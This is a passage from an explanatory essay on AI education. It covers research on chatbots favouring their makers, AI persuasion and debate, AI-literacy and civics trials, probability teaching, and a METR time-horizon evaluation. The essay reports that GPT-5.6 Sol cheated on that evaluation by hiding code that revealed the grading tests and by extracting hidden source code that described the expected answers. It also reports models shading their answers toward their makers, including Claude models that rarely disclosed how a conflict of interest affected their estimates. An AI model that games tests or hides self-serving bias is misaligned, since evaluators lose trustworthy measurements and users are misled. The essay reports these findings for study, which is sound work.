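Philosophers call the tutor's failing insensitivity. Under the sensitivity condition, which Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick defended, someone knows a thing only if she would not believe it if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guru who would say he was reliable even if he weren't. Bayes' theorem suits AI tutors better because it allows for degrees, and an actual tutor's answer might depend partly on whether the model is safe.

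### Do models favour their makers?

The tutor's probabilities in the table are invented, but researchers have measured whether real models are biased towards the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 news stories that were bad for one of seven AI companies. They used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from those companies to discuss the stories. They then scored how favourable each response was and checked whether models responded more favourably when the story was about their own maker than when it was about another company.

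Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI showed evidence of favouring their makers over rivals, but models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such evidence. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means always defending one's maker and always criticising its rivals, xAI's models scored 0.15. That is more bias than it sounds, because a model that scored anywhere near 1 would be so obviously biased that few people would use it.

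In one of the more extreme examples, the user supplied a blog post about Grok, xAI's chatbot, consulting the posts of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI, Grok recommended no changes and praised the company's openness and speed in fixing the problem. A reader who saw only that response might find it reasonable. It took thousands of comparisons to show a pattern, much as it took thousands of surveys to reveal the racial gap in Los Angeles.

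Betley and colleagues instead wrote a prompt in which a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI "bubble" is to burst, and they changed only the company's name. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

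The two sets of results differ on OpenAI, perhaps because a model can give defensive answers about bad news without changing its forecasts. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of their tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its faults. Many of the biases were small, so a real tutor may be much more informative about its maker than the one in the calculation. But a school would have to test the tutor to find out, and the result might not hold for the next version.

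Neither experiment shows that anyone intended the bias. Finke and Casper discuss whether developers added it deliberately, whether it is a side effect of training, or whether it emerged as a form of misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from what people want. The bias would mislead a pupil equally in each case, but the right response for a regulator would depend on the cause.

### Persuasive tutors and paid teachers

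A biased tutor matters more if it is persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 people in Britain. The most persuasive arguments were packed with information, but when the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that these arguments also tended to be the least accurate (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025).

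That is worrying for education, because a good lesson also contains a lot of information, and a pupil cannot check twenty claims in the time it takes to read them. But the researchers wanted the models to persuade people, and some of the models had special training for it. A tutor instructed to teach both sides might behave quite differently.

The University of Oxford (2025) reports that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge ones, so the seven-cent tutor that could reach a million pupils could presumably also persuade them. Finke and Casper cite 2026 work by Hackenburg and others in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to win.

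Companies can also influence what human teachers say about AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aimed to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Teachers need the training, and a union may be better able than most to resist its sponsors' influence. But the cancer drug studies that Alvin Goldman cited are a reason to be cautious about company funding.

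Sponsorship doesn't show that the academy's lessons are biased. An outsider could check for bias by looking at whether the course covers the sponsors' failures as well as their products, and whether teachers learn when not to use AI. If a teacher trained on sponsored materials uses the sponsor's AI tutor, her agreement with it adds little independent evidence that the tutor is right.

### Getting a second source

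Asking a rival company's model helps with favouritism, since Finke and Casper found that models were lenient about their own makers in particular. A pupil who wants to know about OpenAI's record could ask a Google model as well and compare the answers. But a rival's model may be too harsh on a competitor, and every AI company may benefit if the public believes that AI needs little regulation. Rival models can also share errors. If none of them has evidence about a new model's safety beyond the system card, which is the developer's own published report, then five chatbots agreeing that the model is safe still amount to one source.

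Anyone can download and run an open model, and its maker cannot quietly change a downloaded copy, so outsiders can keep testing the same version. Researchers can also read an open model's full written reasoning, while companies often show only a summary for closed ones. This access makes independent evidence easier to collect, though someone still has to do the work. Open models aren't necessarily neutral, however. DeepSeek's models are open, and they were among those that favoured their maker.

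A school could also have people write a short core text and let the AI tutor explain it. The text would cover the questions on which the tutor has a conflict of interest, such as who makes the models, what has gone wrong and who checks them. The tutor could then give extra examples and answer questions about how AI works. The text supplies independent evidence if its writers have their own sources and no company pays them, but much less if they asked a chatbot to write the first draft. It also needs regular revision, which is one of the problems AI tutors were supposed to solve.

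Published tests by outsiders are the best check on what an AI tutor says about safety, provided that the outsiders would report a failure. An auditor who tests the model directly doesn't depend on what the tutor says about it. The tutor might help a pupil read the auditor's report, but she should read the main conclusion herself in case the tutor's summary leaves out something embarrassing.

Pupils can test whether a chatbot favours its maker. Each of 30 pupils gives the chatbot the same invented complaint twice in separate conversations, once about its maker and once about a rival. Another class, which cannot see the company names, decides which response in each pair is more forgiving. If the chatbot has no bias, that class should choose the response about the maker about half the time. It would choose it in 22 or more of the 30 pairs less than 1% of the time, assuming no ties. This exercise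 uses AI to investigate AI without being circular, because the pupils only compare the chatbot's responses and don't have to believe them. A single complaint can't show how the chatbot treats its maker in general, so the pupils would have to try several.

The most ambitious proposal is to have two AIs argue in front of a layperson, in the hope that each will point out the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a story that the judge had not, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the right answer more often, which is more encouraging than the trade-off Hackenburg and colleagues found with a single AI.

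Later results are more mixed. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges. Debate did better than a single AI adviser, but not always better than having the judge answer directly. It helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested human judges on disputed claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. They report that judgments were more accurate with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

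Debate does not by itself supply independent evidence. In the 2024 story experiment, software checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so judges knew which quotations were real. In a debate about whether an unreleased model is safe, the company might not have published the important test results, so neither debater could quote them. If both debaters came from that company, both might also tend to leave out its failures. The debate would be more useful if the debaters came from rival companies and could quote an auditor's published results. The pupil would still have to want to listen, and to use what she learned the next time a company told her its model was safe.

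## Whether lessons change what people do

Proposals to educate the public assume that people will later act on what they learn. A pupil may be able to explain why a ranking tool can be unfair but still accept a wrong ranking ten years later without asking anyone about it. Researchers have studied this problem in civics lessons for decades, and more recently in short lessons on AI.

### Civics lessons and voting

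In 1965 interviewers questioned 1,669 American high school seniors in 97 schools. Kenneth Langton and M. Kent Jennings used the answers in *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States* (1968) to compare students who had taken civics or government courses with students who had not. The two groups hardly differed in their knowledge of politics, their interest in it, or their belief that they could influence the government. Langton and Jennings concluded that the courses were not even a minor source of students' political outlook.

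They found one exception among Black students, who did seem to gain something from the courses, perhaps because most White students had already come across the material elsewhere. Lessons on AI might work similarly, so an average effect close to zero could hide a useful effect on pupils who rarely hear about AI at home.

Thirty years later, Richard Niemi and Jane Junn revised the result about knowledge. Langton and Jennings had measured it with only a few factual questions, while *Civic Education* (1998) used a much longer national test that seniors had taken in 1988. Niemi and Junn estimated that civics courses raised scores by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for differences such as family background. Students also did better if their classes had covered a wide range of topics and discussed current events. But students who took more civics may already have been more interested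 in it, and the test didn't measure what they did after leaving school.

The best evidence on behavior comes from Democracy Prep, a network of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) that began in New York. Its pupils visit lawmakers, campaign to get adults to vote, and carry out a project on a public problem. When too many children applied, the schools offered places by lottery. In *Can Charter Schools Boost Civic Participation?* (2020), Brian Gill and colleagues looked up about a thousand former applicants in voter records. They estimated that attending Democracy Prep raised registration and voting in the 2016 election by more than 10 percentage points each. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, partly because many children who were offered a place went to school elsewhere.

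The Democracy Prep results are strong evidence that a school can change what its pupils do years later. They are weaker evidence for any particular lesson, because the pupils attended schools organised entirely around citizenship, and those schools may also have raised voting by teaching reading and mathematics well. A ministry that adds eight hours of AI lessons to the timetable shouldn't expect a similar effect.

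Tom Donbavand and Bryony Hoskins looked for more such evidence in *Citizenship Education for Political Engagement* (2021), a review of controlled trials, but found only 25. On the whole, the trials supported participatory teaching, whole-school programmes and teacher training. They provided less evidence that knowledge alone changes behaviour.

Some effective teaching may not be about politics. In *Making Young Voters* (2020), John Holbein and Sunshine Hillygus argue that most young Americans already intend to vote, but many don't follow through. Their evidence includes Fast Track, a programme that taught children self-control and social skills. Children randomly assigned to it were more likely to vote as adults. An applicant who complains about an algorithm also has to follow through, by finding the right office, meeting a deadline and writing again when nobody replies.

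### Fifteen minutes as a language model

The most direct test of whether an AI lesson changes what people do is *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which tried a tutorial called LLMimic on American adults recruited online. In about 15 minutes, the player takes the role of a language model and goes through three stages of its training. First the player guesses the next word in a text, and an error score rises after a bad guess. Next the player answers questions by imitating sample answers. Last, the player chooses between two acceptable answers and earns a reward for picking the better one. The tutorial also explains why models make things up and how they can use emotional appeals or personal details to persuade.

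About half of the participants played LLMimic, and the others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to interact with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and marked certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or picked the hotel the agent was promoting. Everyone had been told that no real money would change hands.

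| Situation | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic | Average payment by those who paid, video | Average payment by those who paid, LLMimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% | $62.54 | $71.81 |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | $60.82 | $43.18 |
| Hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | – | – |
| All 274 people | 59.4% | 48.2% | – | – |

Fan and colleagues report that LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so this does not mean that people were 42% less likely to be persuaded. The agents persuaded 79 of 133 people (59%) after the video and 68 of 141 (48%) after LLMimic, a difference of 11 percentage points. The odds were 1.46 after the video and 0.93 after LLMimic, which is 36% lower. The reduction becomes 42%, an odds ratio of 0.58, once the researchers adjust for the situation and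 for differences between people, such as education and experience with AI.

The statistical evidence is fragile. The p-value is 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If the tutorial did nothing, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about 4.5% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34, a very large effect, to 0.99, almost none. A simple test of the raw totals, 79 out of 133 against 68 out of 141, gives a p-value of about 0.06. None of the three situations shows a statistically significant effect on its own, though the difference is in the same direction in each. But Fan and colleagues registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they chose the analysis for its result.

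Part of the 11-point gap also comes from chance differences in which agent people met. More of the people who had played LLMimic met the agent without a cause, which had the lowest success rate of the three, and fewer met the charity's agent, which had the highest. If both groups had been split the same way among the three agents, the gap would have been about 9 points.

LLMimic players who agreed to donate to the charity promised more than donors in the other group. Counting everyone who refused as zero, the average in the charity situation was about $50 per person after LLMimic and $47 after the video, so the tutorial didn't reduce donations overall. With the agent that had no cause, the averages were about $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. That would be encouraging, but the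 figures for the agent without a cause depend on just 11 people in each group who agreed to pay, and it's easier to be generous when nobody has to hand over the money.

It also isn't clear which part of the tutorial mattered. Shortly before an AI tried to persuade them, the players had practised writing persuasive messages and read about manipulation, neither of which was part of the video. The effect may come from understanding how companies train models, or from a timely warning, which a poster could give just as well. LLMimic also lowered the success rate of the charity's agent, so people who learn to resist AI might resist an accurate AI tutor too.

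### Two hours in a French middle school

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied something closer to an ordinary lesson. At one French middle school, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

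Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupil could use or rewrite. The researchers had left information the chatbot needed out of half of these prompts, without telling the pupils. As a made-up example, the problem might ask why a plant wilted after someone watered it with seawater, while the suggested prompt asked only why plants wilt.

The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, and the others 66.7%. When they accepted one, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at recognising when the chatbot's answer was inadequate. Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, about one point more than the other group's.

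These are useful habits, and the difference in follow-up questions in particular is large. But the workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), and the statistics don't rule out that the workshop made them more likely to reject both kinds of prompt. Rejecting a prompt only helps if the pupil can write a better one. Pupils without the workshop tended to get worse results when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, while workshop pupils did not.

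The school chose which classes attended by timetable rather than at random, so one group might have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The main analysis accounts for each pupil answering several problems, but not for classmates sharing teachers and influencing each other, so the p-values probably understate the true uncertainty.

Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not make people rely less on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The French workshop may have done better because pupils practised the behaviour the test measured, but one success and one failure are not enough to tell.

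### Feeling literate and being literate

The easiest way to evaluate an AI course is to ask pupils how much they have learned. LLMimic did well by this measure. People who had played it rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. They also rated themselves more able to choose tools for programming an AI, although they had only imitated one, for a quarter of an hour. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings of their ability to prevent AI from influencing them, which the experiment went on to test.

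People with higher ratings were not noticeably harder to persuade either. So if LLMimic changed what people did, it apparently changed something the questionnaire didn't measure. In the French school, pupils' scores on the science problems had almost no correlation with their answers to a questionnaire about generative AI (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match) or to a general one about how they monitor their own thinking (0.04). Clerc and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the AI questionnaire for this age group. A school that relied on such questionnaires to judge its courses could easily keep an ineffective one or drop an effective one.

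Tests of knowledge are more reliable, but they also need a comparison group. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 American adults questions about realistic AI problems, such as a recruiting tool that marks down women. Participants then used an interactive tutorial, read the same material as a plain document, or got no lesson, before answering more questions. On one topic, scores rose from 53% to 67% correct among people who used the interactive tutorial, but they also rose from 46% to 58% among people who got no lesson. Across all topics, after allowing for earlier scores, the three groups did not differ significantly. On questions about language models, all three tended to get slightly worse.

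People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may judge their own work with it less accurately. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI, or more skill at appraising it critically, were more confident and less accurate about their own results. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which describes the two experiments in the published version, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so lack of effort is probably not the explanation.

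The literacy scores were again self-ratings, so this result does not establish that AI literacy makes people overconfident. Someone who tends to rate herself highly will do so both on a questionnaire about AI and when asked how many problems she got right. High ratings on the two would then go together even among people who had never taken a lesson. Fernandes and colleagues did not teach anyone about AI, so they could not separate the effect of knowledge from that of a confident personality.

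The size of the error also depends on the model. Participants thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18 of the problems, but it averaged fewer than 14. Much of their error about their own performance therefore came from overestimating the AI. They used a version from May 2024, and people who expect a newer model to solve nearly all such problems may well be right. But people could make the same mistake on any task that is still too hard for the AI.

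In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly avoided the problem of self-ratings by testing what people knew. In seven studies, people with lower AI literacy were generally more willing to use AI. For example, undergraduates who scored lower were more willing to use it for their assignments. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company.

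Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can predict whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does, and want to use it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. The explanation fits another of their results. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the relationship reverses, and people who know more about AI are more willing to use it.

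Citizens who find AI less magical may be slower to let it make decisions about people, which campaigners for AI education might welcome. But Tully and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy tended to consider AI more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. Such people might write fewer of their own letters with AI and also see less need to regulate it. Here too, the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge, so the results don't show whether a lesson would make a less knowledgeable person think or act like a more knowledgeable one. Receptivity also measures demand for AI, not how closely people watch it.

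### A trial that counts complaints

None of these experiments with AI lessons tested people more than two days after the lesson, and none recorded a vote, a complaint, a request for documents or any other act of public oversight. Gill and colleagues did measure voting years later, but they studied general citizenship education.

The short-term results may not carry over to harder situations. In the LLMimic experiment, an agent made its request and the participant only had to say no. An applicant whom software has ranked wrongly must notice that something is off, suspect the software, and take the time to complain, usually with nothing on her screen to prompt her. A trial could test directly whether lessons help in such cases, though it would need more pupils and would have to run longer than the studies so far.

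Suppose 180 secondary schools volunteer for a trial and are randomly assigned to three equal groups. The first group teaches eight hours of AI civics, in which pupils practise finding out who runs an AI system and how to challenge it. The second spends eight hours teaching pupils to use AI skilfully. The third keeps its usual timetable and gets the lessons after the trial.

A year later, each school uses software to give 50 pupils places in clubs and sports teams. Under a simple, public rule, any pupil whose first choice still has a free place gets it. The researchers arrange for the software to break this rule for 25 of the 50. All the pupils get a short notice with their result and the name of the office that reviews mistakes. The researchers record who asks for a review. An ethics committee and the parents would have to agree beforehand to some concealment, and the school would have to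 correct every mistake within a few weeks.

If the lessons double complaints from the half of the class with correct results as well as from the half with wrong ones, they have taught pupils to complain but not to spot a mistake. Clerc and colleagues had a similar difficulty with prompts.

The trial has to be large because few people complain. Suppose 10% of wrongly treated pupils in the ordinary schools ask for a review, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. If pupils acted independently, each group would need about 690 wrongly treated pupils. But pupils at the same school talk to each other and share teachers. If 5% of the variation lies between schools and each school has 25 wrongly treated pupils, each group needs 2.2 times as many, or roughly 1,500 pupils across 60 schools.

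Comparing the two kinds of lesson would also help test Data & Society's claim that AI literacy shifts responsibility from institutions to individuals. If the claim is right, pupils who learned to use AI skilfully should be more likely than pupils in ordinary schools to blame themselves for a bad result, and perhaps less likely to complain about it. If they complain more, the claim looks wrong, at least for lessons like these.

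Where the law allows it, the researchers could look up voter records when the pupils reach voting age, though they should not expect to learn much from them. With 3,000 pupils in each group and turnout near 50%, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is about 7 percentage points, and eight hours of lessons will probably have a smaller effect. Voting records also don't show whether someone thought about AI when they voted. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and try to follow up every pupil in the chosen schools, including those who were ill on the day of the lesson, so that absences don't make the lessons look more effective than they were.

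The hardest part to test is whether pupils notice a harm that no single result reveals. The researchers could set the software to give pupils from one neighbourhood their first choice less often when a club has more applicants than places. Each of these pupils would just seem unlucky. To discover the pattern, someone would need the confidence to ask the school for the totals and enough training in probability to work out whether the gap was too large to be chance.

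## Whether understanding probability improves public judgment

Suppose 40 pupils apply for 20 places in a club, half of them from each of two neighbourhoods, and the school's software gives one neighbourhood 12 places and the other 8. A fair lottery would give the second neighbourhood 8 places or fewer about one time in six, so this result is little reason to suspect the software. If the second neighbourhood got only 6 places, suspicion would be reasonable, because a fair lottery would produce a result that low only about one time in 80. That result would be weaker evidence if a pupil had found it by searching through 80 clubs, because about one such result would be expected by chance.

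Adults need the same kind of reasoning for AI policy. A council that buys software to detect fraud has to know how many honest people the software will accuse. A regulator has to take very rare failures seriously, because a model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million will do so about 100 times a day if people have 100 million conversations with it daily. Voters have to decide how much prevention to pay for when specialists give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Training in probability should help with these decisions, but one well-known experiment suggests that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their own side.

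### Nine guilty people out of 59

Imagine a benefits office where 1% of claims are fraudulent. It buys an AI system that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. If the system flags a claim, how likely is it that the claimant cheated?

Of 1,000 claims, 10 are fraudulent, and the system flags 9 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990 honest claims, or about 50. That makes about 59 flagged claims, of which 9 are fraudulent, so a flagged claimant has about a 15% chance of being guilty. It is easy to mistake this chance for 90%, which is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags.

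Natural frequencies state probabilities as counts of cases, such as "9 out of 59", instead of as percentages or conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, and people easily confuse it with the reverse. The 90% is the chance that the system flags a fraudulent claim, but the office wants the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer as the counts, (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%, but fewer people can see why.

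Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the office does after the system flags someone. If an officer checks the flagged files, she reads 59 instead of 1,000 and still finds nearly all the fraud. If the office stops payments immediately, about 50 honest people lose their income along with the 9 who cheated.

The answer also depends on how common fraud is. If the supplier tested the system on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims, the system would have flagged 450 of the fraudulent claims and 25 of the honest ones. The supplier could then truthfully advertise that 95% of flagged claims were fraudulent. A councillor who didn't ask about the test sample would expect far fewer false accusations than the office would make.

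Another common trick is to state a change without its starting point. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which supporters said reduced the risk of dying from the disease by 25%. That meant one fewer death from it for every 1,000 women. A developer who announces that a new model gives half as many dangerous answers might mean a drop from 2 in 100,000 answers to 1, or from 2 in 10 to 1.

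### Teaching people to count cases

Doctors make the same mistakes, although they see test results every week. Gigerenzer and Edwards, in *Simple tools for understanding risks*, list conditional probabilities among the most confusing ways to present medical statistics. They describe an experiment in which 48 doctors, with an average of 14 years' experience, estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. The right answer was about 8%. Doctors given conditional probabilities gave answers from 1% to 90%, and very few were right. Most of those given natural frequencies were right or nearly so.

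In 2007 the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tested 160 gynaecologists and found the same confusion, as he recounts in an article for the Association for Psychological Science. Only 21% picked the right answer from four options, which is worse than guessing. After he taught them to turn the percentages into counts, 87% got it right. He retested them at the end of the training session, so the result doesn't show what they later told their patients.

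There is better evidence that the skill lasts. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested a computer course that took less than two hours. Some people learned to put the numbers into Bayes' theorem, and others learned to draw the cases as counts in grids or trees. Those who worked with counts did better straight afterwards and kept more of what they had learned when tested again weeks later. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, got a similar result with 113 students. The method made no difference right after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the rest.

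Gigerenzer reports in *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) that a Cochrane review, which pools the results of earlier studies, concluded that health professionals and consumers understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. Teaching people to use natural frequencies takes two hours, a quarter of the time Beijing requires for AI lessons each year. The method will still work when today's AI models are obsolete.

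In the classroom, the teacher supplies all the numbers, but a benefits office may not know how much fraud there is, because nobody counts the fraud that goes undetected. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the system had passed. The most useful thing the lesson could teach citizens may therefore be the habit of asking for the missing number, but none of these studies tested whether people ask for it.

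### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

A citizen can assume that somebody could count the fraud system's errors, but the people measuring some AI systems are unsure what they have measured.

METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this in June while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*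 (2026) points out.

Sol complicated the evaluation by cheating. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got a different result for each way of treating such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
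| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The same behavior gives a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four tasks are left out. METR's revised January 2026 collection also has only 31 tasks, out of 228, that would take a person eight hours or more, so dropping a few of them matters a lot. The interval in the middle row runs from about a day and a half of work to more than five years.

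METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so a citizen shouldn't cite 11.3 hours as settled, or 270 hours as proof that Sol can do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. She can reasonably conclude that Sol completes some software tasks that would take a skilled person most of a day, and that it cheats a lot, since METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

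The most relevant row depends on her question. An employer who needs honest work should look at the first row. A regulator might worry more about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions. But even the regulator cannot simply use the last row, because stealing a hidden answer takes some skill but doesn't show that the model could have worked the answer out.

METR used other evidence, the long-term trend and further test results from OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A reader who understood only confidence intervals would have missed these caveats, which affect how much the numbers can be trusted.

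### What a 10% chance of catastrophe can mean

A meteorologist who says there is a 10% chance of rain can check that figure by looking up many similar days and counting how many were wet. Estimates of the chance that building advanced AI will end badly can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases to count.

A probability for a single event confuses people even when there are similar cases to count. Gigerenzer and Edwards describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many took this to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and patients were less anxious once he put it that way. A forecaster who gives a probability of an AI catastrophe cannot clear up the confusion in this way, because there is no group of similar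 cases to count.

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that a probability can measure how strongly someone believes something, and that the bets she would accept show how strong the belief is. On this view, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 thinks it is as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Under the rules of probability, she can't also give a 15% chance of the same catastrophe by 2050, because anything that happens by 2050 also happens by 2100. But those rules don't determine whether she should start at 1% or 50%.

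How hopeful people are about AI depends heavily on what they compare it with. Someone who thinks of electricity and aviation will remember that people learned to make dangerous technologies safer, while someone who thinks of what happened to other animals when humans arrived will be less hopeful. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so teaching them probability alone would not resolve their disagreement.

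People who hear a forecast can benefit from asking what the number covers. "Catastrophe" might mean a million deaths or human extinction. The forecast may also assume that governments will act. If a forecaster gives only a 2% chance of catastrophe because she expects strict regulation, a politician who quotes the 2% as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood her.

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree about policy. Suppose a testing rule would cost $1 billion and prevent a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should value the rule at $100 billion, and someone who puts it at 1% should value it at $10 billion, so both should support it. On these figures, only someone who put the risk below 0.1% would have reason to object. In practice, people would probably argue instead about whether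 the rule prevents a tenth of the risk, which may be just as hard to know.

### Why the dates are decades apart

Experts also disagree by decades about when general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, will arrive. Some of the gap comes from how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines being able to do every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The survey is too old to show what researchers think now, but it shows that a change of wording can shift the forecast by 69 years.

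Experts also differ about whether recent trends, such as the growth of time horizons, will continue. A modest disagreement can produce very different forecasts of when general AI will arrive. Suppose one expert thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, and another thinks the chance is 2%. Starting from 2026, the chance that it has arrived reaches 50% after about 7 years, in 2033, on the first estimate and after about 35 years, in 2061, on the second, which a newspaper would report as a 28-year disagreement.

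Waiting is a slow way to find out which expert is right. If a citizen finds the two experts equally credible at first and five years pass without general AI, she should think there is about a 60% chance that the expert with the slower forecast is right, only a little more than the 50% she started with. If general AI does arrive within that time, she should favour the expert with the faster forecast, but the policy that depended on the forecast may be too late.

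### A 45-minute lesson in forecasting

Researchers have learned more from questions whose answers are known within months. Starting in 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) used the tournament to test whether training makes people's forecasts more accurate.

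They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If the event happens, her score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, her score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

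The scoring rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.42 if she says so and 0.50 if she exaggerates to 90%, where lower is better. Political commentary usually rewards overconfidence, because confident guests are more likely to be invited back.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to get no training, training in imagining different futures, or training in probability. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some people worked alone and others in teams. The table gives average first-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

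| | Forecasts in the first week | Forecasts in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The training helped, and the benefit lasted through a forecasting season of several months. For people working alone, it reduced the average score by less than a tenth, a modest improvement from a very short lesson. By the last week, working in a team had helped more than the training. In the second year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters in elite teams, which scored just 0.07 in the last week.

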